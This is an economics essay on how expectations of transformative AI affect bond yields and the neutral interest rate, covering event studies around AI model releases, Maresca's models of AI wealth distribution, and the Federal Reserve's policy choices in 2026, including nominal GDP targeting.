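The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Around these dates, Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too. The economists compared these results with those for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. The fall was statistically significant using 15 trading days on either side of each release (p = 0.04, after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not using 30 (p = 0.13). More than half of the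 releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap a great deal.

Christensen and Rudebusch track four estimates of the neutral rate over three-day windows around 26 releases, so unrelated news has less effect on the results. The estimates exclude the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. They fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, though they rose by more than a percentage point on average between their lows in 2020–21 and September 2025. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of that rise.

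PIMCO reports a larger effect. It tracked the real interest rate that bond prices imply for the five years starting five years ahead. On 43 days with major model releases since January 2023, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek, this rate fell by a total of about one percentage point. Over the whole period it rose by about one point, so it rose by about two points on all other days combined. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and that half does not reflect a change in the expected neutral rate.

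These three studies are good evidence that yields fell around these releases, but they overlap too much to be three separate confirmations that AI news lowers rates. Christensen and Rudebusch took their release dates from Andrews and Farboodi, with one correction. PIMCO's sample covers much of the same period and the same companies, and all three studies use the US bond market.

### Whether falling yields undermine the theory

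Yields react only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. If the new models disappointed investors, expected growth and yields would both fall, as the theory predicts. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, offered lower expected growth as one explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its own question with a plain "No".

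The later version makes that reading much less convincing. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier, but not around the 13 that moved it later. So yields fell most when AI progress looked faster than expected. In the simple model, the fall in yields around all 30 releases would mean that expected annual consumption growth dropped by almost 1.5 percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic about growth during an AI boom.

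Alternatively, AI news may make US government debt look safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. PIMCO points to precautionary saving, but Christensen and Rudebusch, like Horwich, find no sign of it in data on saving. Another possibility is that the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy owners, whose extra saving would increase demand for safe bonds.

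Some evidence suggests that yields depend on how widely investors expect the gains to be shared. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. That is roughly what one would expect if investors thought open models would spread the gains more widely. The samples are small, though, and open and closed models differ in other ways.

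The event studies therefore count against the simple view that good news about AI raises safe interest rates. They also make it riskier to treat low yields as evidence of pessimism about AI, since investors seem to have bought bonds in response to some of the best news. But the studies don't test what would happen if investors came to expect 30% growth. That expectation could still outweigh the forces that now push yields down.

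### Who would own the growth

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which the effect of expected AI on interest rates depends on who benefits from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human work on arrival, and households receive the income from that work in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. Households therefore compete to build up capital beforehand. Lending to someone else means falling behind, so lenders demand a high interest rate.

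Maresca ran the model with two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus.

| Beliefs about arrival | Race for capital? | One-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The rows without a race correspond to Chow and colleagues' argument, except that they leave out extinction. They are a more realistic benchmark than 31% because they allow for uncertainty about when AI arrives and whether it arrives at all. Today's 30-year real yield of about 3% is still only about half the yield in these rows. The one-year rate barely changes in them, which is another reason to look at long-term bonds.

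The race raises interest rates a great deal, but this result depends on doubtful assumptions. Households start out saving about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme, and only capital counts toward a household's share of the income from AI. If government bonds also counted, people would want to hold them for the same reason as capital, and the gap between the interest rate and the return on capital would disappear. Since heavy saving drives that return down, the race could then lower interest rates.

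His later model reaches the opposite result. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect to lose their wages. They expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more and accept a lower rate.

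This challenges the premise that faster growth would make people save less, since only those who expect to share in the growth would do so. The model only covers growth up to 11%, so it doesn't show that rates would stay low at 30%. But 11% is far above modern American growth rates, and Maresca finds that the prospect of such growth would lower bond yields only slightly at any maturity. If he is right, investors could expect growth that fast while the 30-year real yield stayed close to where it would have been without AI.

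## What a higher neutral rate would mean for the Federal Reserve

The Fed can't tell from bond yields how far an AI boom would raise the neutral rate, so policymakers would have to judge for themselves. Beckworth and his coauthors think that the Fed misjudged the last productivity boom and that its mistake contributed to the housing boom of the 2000s.

### The productivity surge after 2001

When productivity grows faster, each unit of output costs less to make, and inflation tends to fall. Selgin and colleagues argue that after 2001 Fed officials thought low inflation allowed them to keep interest rates low. The growth model in their paper implied that rates should have been higher.

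The paper's most persuasive evidence is the officials' own words. In February 2000, before the worst of the dot-com crash, Fed governor Laurence Meyer worried that expected productivity gains were driving up share prices and spending. He proposed a quarter-point increase, and the rate-setting committee agreed. But in December 2003 David Stockton, a Fed staff economist, told the committee that it could keep its rate "below equilibrium levels" until late 2006 without inflation accelerating. In October 2004 Roger Ferguson, the vice chairman, acknowledged that rapid productivity growth pushes the neutral rate up, and cited an estimate of 3% for mid-2002. The actual real rate had only just risen above zero for the first time in three years, but Ferguson defended the policy. These officials knew the theory but thought low inflation allowed them to keep rates below neutral.

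Low inflation can hide loose policy because wages adjust slowly. If productivity jumps and the Fed keeps prices rising at the usual pace, firms' costs fall relative to their prices. Their profits rise for a while, and investors bid up asset prices.

To measure the Fed's error, Selgin and colleagues calculate a productivity gap, which is the real federal funds rate minus a neutral rate estimated from productivity growth. If the estimated neutral rate were 3% and the real funds rate were −0.5%, the gap would be −3.5 percentage points, which would mean policy was much too loose. Their quarterly series runs from 1970 to 2006. By this measure, policy was loose in the 1970s, tight during Paul Volcker's campaign against inflation and roughly neutral at the time of the dot-com crash. The gap became increasingly negative from 2002 and reached its lowest point of the period at the height of the housing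 boom.

The measure fits other signs of loose policy fairly well. Allowing for a lag, it has an R² of 0.65 with the output gap (the difference between actual and sustainable output) and 0.38 with housing starts. The R² is 0.80 with the gap between the funds rate and the rate a Taylor rule prescribes, but the actual funds rate is on both sides of that comparison, which raises the correlation. The output-gap series also comes from a model built on the assumption that low real rates raise output. The fit is weakest with housing starts, which are the most independent check of the three.

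Selgin and colleagues also estimate how the Fed usually reacted to productivity. They use a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, and count a change as a productivity shock only if it permanently alters the level of TFP. In their 2015 estimates, the Fed usually cut its rate after a positive shock and output then rose above its sustainable level, which suggests that the Fed typically eased too much. A cut can still be right if the surge keeps surprising people, as in one of the Chicago Fed's simulations.

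### Bernanke's and Summers's explanations

Bernanke and Summers both think the neutral rate itself had fallen, but they attribute the fall to different causes. Bernanke points to a global saving glut. Incomes in developing countries were growing faster than those countries could create safe assets, so their savers bought American ones. Summers points to secular stagnation, a lasting shortage of investment relative to what people want to save. If either is right, the Fed bears little blame for the boom.

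In *Was Monetary Policy Loose During the Housing Boom?* (2015), Beckworth concedes that one important fact seems to favor Bernanke and others who disagree with him. The term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, fell by about 1.4 percentage points in the two years from 2003. Beckworth replies that the Fed itself caused part of the fall. Many countries tied their currencies to the dollar, so when the Fed eased they had to buy dollars, which they then invested in US government and mortgage-agency debt. In his work with Chris Crowe, deviations of the funds rate from the Taylor rule account for almost half of the buildup in foreign reserves between 1997 and 2006. The rest could have other explanations, including Bernanke's.

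A stronger objection, from a reader of the post, is that the neutral rate depends on future growth, and people might reasonably expect a burst of productivity to fade. Beckworth's best evidence against this is that a consensus forecast of productivity growth over the following ten years rose during the surge, so forecasters, at least, thought the surge would last.

Beckworth had raised some of these points with Bernanke at the time. In a July 2004 letter quoted by Selgin and colleagues, Bernanke agreed that deflation caused by greater supply tends to raise real interest rates. He added that the economy had been below potential when the funds rate approached zero in 2003, so worries about deflation were justified. Beckworth's post cites later estimates of the output gap that all show the economy overheating during the boom, but the Fed didn't have those estimates when it set rates. The 2015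 paper makes a good case that policy was too loose in hindsight, but a weaker case that officials should have seen how much too loose it was.

### Warsh and his colleagues on AI

The same disagreement returned in 2026 over AI. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, argued that the supply-side benefits of the AI boom justified keeping rates low, as Alan Greenspan had done in the 1990s. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) contrasted this with Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee's view that the right policy depends on whether people already expect the boom.

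Goolsbee argued that few people in 1995 had noticed productivity accelerating, so output could grow quickly without much inflation and the Fed had room for lower rates. By 1999 everyone knew about the boom, and companies and shareholders were spending the gains in advance, which Goolsbee called "counting-the-chickens" behavior. The Fed raised rates. Goolsbee warned that if the Fed didn't respond to such behavior, rates would have to go even higher later. Axios wrote that 2026 looked more like 1999, since AI is if anything more widely anticipated than the internet was.

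Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson and Governor Michael Barr had already questioned Warsh's conclusion in February. Both suggested that productivity growth from AI could mean higher interest rates, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Barr said the boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He thought that AI could raise the neutral rate in the long run and that its demand for energy could add to inflation sooner, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary*. Jefferson said data-center construction "could raise inflation temporarily, absent offsetting monetary policy actions" (GlobeSt, 2026).

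Even if Warsh is right that AI lowers inflation, he could be wrong that it permits lower rates, because AI may also raise the neutral rate. The Taylor rule in the 2015 paper lowers the policy rate by 1.5 points for each point that inflation falls and raises it by one point for each point that the neutral rate rises. Suppose AI lowers inflation by half a point and raises the neutral rate by one point. Under the rule, the Fed should cut by 0.75 points for the lower inflation and raise by 1 point for the higher neutral rate, a net increase of a quarter point. Inflation would have to fall by two thirds of a point to offset the rise in the neutral rate. If the Fed ignored that rise, it would cut by 0.75 points and wrongly think it was following the rule.

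This is close to the mistake that Beckworth and his coauthors found in 2003. Their paper predates Warsh's argument by more than a decade, though, so applying it to Warsh is an inference rather than Beckworth's own verdict.

AI may also make unemployment harder to interpret. Lisa Cook, another governor, warned in her *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* that people could lose jobs to AI while the economy as a whole was running at full capacity. Lower interest rates might then do little for those workers and still push up inflation.

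### Interest rates in December 2026

Warsh has been chair since the spring and has so far raised rates instead of cutting them. On September 16, Warsh (2026) announced a quarter-point increase, the first in three years, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. He kept the range unchanged on October 28, describing productivity growth as strong but inflation as too high. The next decision is due on December 9, and RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) forecasts a rise to between 4% and 4.25%. Investors put the chance of that increase at about 96%, according to Hamrick, who writes a newsletter on the economy.

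Some officials want to go further. Two members of the committee voted for a rate increase in October, and Christopher Waller favors a half-point increase in December, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). Waller noted that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over three months.

Warsh is still optimistic about AI, saying at a San Francisco Fed conference in November that it could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, notes that he didn't mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-center construction for part of it. Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, attributes Warsh's tougher line since August to a rise in long-term Treasury yields. Alberto Musalem, president of the St.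 Louis Fed, had warned in May that holding rates too low on faith in AI could push long-term rates up if the public came to doubt the 2% inflation target (Reuters, carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE).

Policy in December 2026 doesn't look tight even if AI has not raised the neutral rate. The middle of the Fed's range is about 3.9%, and Warsh put core inflation at 3.2% for August. If people expect inflation to stay at that level, the real policy rate is about 0.7%. That is slightly loose if the neutral rate is 1%. If the neutral rate is 2%, policy is loose by 1.3 points, and a single quarter-point increase would still leave it loose by about a point.

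### Nominal GDP targeting

Under the nominal GDP target that Beckworth favors, faster real growth means lower inflation, because growth in total spending is roughly the sum of the two. The Fed doesn't have to ease in response.

In the 2015 paper, Selgin and colleagues propose a target of about 5% a year for spending growth, the average during the calm decades before the 2008 crisis. Their rule for the federal funds rate starts from the estimated neutral rate, including expected inflation. It adds the amount by which spending growth exceeds 5%, plus half the percentage by which the level of spending is above its target path. If spending were growing at 6% and were already 2% above the path, the Fed would set its rate 2 percentage points above neutral. The rule gives a rate of 3.5% for mid-2003, when the actual rate was about 1%, and about 6.5% for late 2004, when the actual rate was about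 2%.

The rule still needs an estimate of the neutral rate, but it corrects for errors in it. If the Fed's estimate is one percentage point too low, spending drifts upward until it is 2% above the path. The rule then adds half of that gap, or one point, to the interest rate, which cancels the error.

Beckworth's milder proposal uses nominal GDP only as a cross-check on policy. The benchmark for nominal GDP growth is the Fed's estimate of potential growth plus 2%, and the Fed would respond only to persistent departures from it. The table compares the approaches after potential growth rises from 2% to 3%. In the table, the neutral real rate rises from 1% to 2%, as it does when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1.

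| | Before the boom | 2% inflation target | Fixed 4% spending target | Cross-check, with potential growth updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential growth | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Nominal GDP growth | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Inflation | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Neutral real rate | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Neutral federal funds rate | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Under the fixed target, the funds rate stays at 3% even though the real neutral rate has doubled, because inflation has fallen by as much as the real rate has risen. Beckworth can therefore claim that AI will raise real rates without predicting a higher federal funds rate. With an elasticity of 0.7, the funds rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Because the real rate rises as inflation falls, a productivity boom shouldn't bring the funds rate closer to zero, where the Fed runs out of room to cut.

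The cross-check loses much of this once the Fed recognizes that potential growth is 3%. The benchmark then rises to 5% and inflation returns to 2%, just as under an inflation target. The cross-check is more useful before the Fed notices, when spending growth of 5% would look one percentage point too fast against the old benchmark of 4%. An official who watched only inflation would see nothing wrong at 2%.

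### How lower prices spread the gains

Beckworth's preference for letting inflation fall comes largely from Selgin's book *Less Than Zero* (1997), which proposes a productivity norm, under which prices fall when productivity rises. If hourly pay stays flat and productivity grows by 3% a year, prices fall by about 3% a year, and everyone with a steady income can buy more. Writing for the Cato Institute, Selgin describes the 2015 paper as an application of this norm.

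In the Mercatus Center interview, Beckworth offered this as Selgin's answer to the fear that only the owners of AI will benefit. It is a good answer for people who keep their jobs and for pensioners on fixed incomes, but cheaper goods do little to help someone who has lost all their pay. Halperin told Beckworth that redistribution should be done through taxes and public spending, and that monetary policy can at best avoid making the transition worse.

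Halperin and Daniele Caratelli have found another reason to let prices fall. Their model includes menu costs, the fixed costs of changing a price, such as paying staff to replace labels. Halperin explained the argument with an imaginary town of 100 firms, in which one firm becomes more productive and should charge 10% less relative to the others. If the central bank holds the average price steady, that firm must cut its price and the other 99 must each raise theirs by about 0.1%, so all 100 pay the menu cost. If the central bank lets the average fall, only the more productive firm has to change its price.

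In the standard textbook model, a stable inflation rate is the best policy because firms can change their prices only at random times. Halperin thinks menu costs fit the data better, since firms changed prices much more often during the large shocks of the pandemic. He adds that slow-moving wages, fixed debts and imperfect information are also reasons for something like nominal GDP targeting. Beckworth supports it "simply on practical grounds" and considers it easier to explain than the ideal policy of any particular model.

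The menu-cost argument depends on uneven productivity gains. If AI made all 100 firms equally more productive, no relative price would need to change. The central bank could keep every price the same by letting wages rise, whereas a fixed spending target would force all 100 firms to cut their prices. AI seems likely to help software companies much more than builders at first, which supports Halperin's case, but the argument would weaken as the technology spread. Slow-moving wages would then be the better reason for letting prices fall.

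### When the investment comes before the productivity

Fast growth in potential output is hard to recognize when it begins, as the Philadelphia Fed speech warned, and two measures of productivity growth already differ. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan report in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (2026) that US total factor productivity has grown by 1.58% a year since the start of 2023, up from a ten-year average of 1.09%. After adjustment for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, the figure is 1.16%, barely above its average of 1.11%. Selgin and colleagues chose the unadjusted series, so their method would now show a rise in the neutral rate, but it would show almost none if applied to the adjusted series.

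A mistake in either direction would be harmful. If the Fed raised its estimate of potential growth to 3% while actual potential growth was still 2%, Beckworth's cross-check would allow 5% spending growth, and inflation would settle at 3%. A fixed 4% target for spending growth avoids that error, which is a strong argument for this stricter version of his proposal.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, which the St. Louis Fed published in December 2026, shows why inflation may rise before AI starts to lower it. Firms must train workers and reorganize production before they can benefit from a new technology, which meanwhile leaves fewer people and machines to make goods. When the technology's potential jumps by 1%, spending on this preparation rises by about 7% and measured TFP falls by about 0.4%. Hours worked rise by 1.4%, and inflation goes up as workers spend their extra pay.

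The two economists then replace the Fed's usual behavior with a much stricter response to inflation. Inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less and hours worked rise by only 0.6%, yet firms adopt the technology almost as quickly. That would let the Fed restrain an AI boom without losing the later gains. But the result relies heavily on the assumption that firms can't use the technology without the preparation, and so go ahead with it at almost any interest rate. The supporting evidence comes from bank loans since early 2023. Banks expanded investment credit to suppliers of the AI buildout by about 6% more than to their other customers, although the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Those suppliers sell the equipment and services, though, and the companies that have to reorganize around AI may be more sensitive to borrowing costs.

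In another version, firms prepare for a breakthrough that never arrives. They cut investment, workers lose income, and output and inflation fall below what they would otherwise have been. The Fed would then need to reverse course quickly. A spending target would require this, because nominal GDP would drop below its path.

Nominal GDP targeting also handles the investment boom reasonably well, since extra demand raises total spending whether or not productivity has improved. Warsh reported real growth of 2.4% for the first half of 2026, and Hamrick gives a revised annual rate of 4.3% for the third quarter. With inflation a little above 3%, total spending probably grew at an annual rate of roughly 5.5% in the first half and 7.5% in the third quarter. Both rates exceed a benchmark of 4% or 5%, so the Fed would have reason to tighten on Beckworth's measure even if AI had already raised potential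 growth to 3%.

Bad supply shocks are a harder test for a spending target, which lets inflation rise when oil becomes scarce or tariffs raise costs, on the assumption that people will see the increase as temporary. If potential growth fell to 1% for several years, a 4% target would mean 3% inflation throughout. US inflation has already been above 2% for more than five years, and Waller says that businesses now think customers will accept price increases of about 3%. Selgin and colleagues reply that a spending target still anchors inflation in the long run, because growth eventually returns to its average. That may not reassure a public that judges the Fed by prices and is unfamiliar with nominal GDP.
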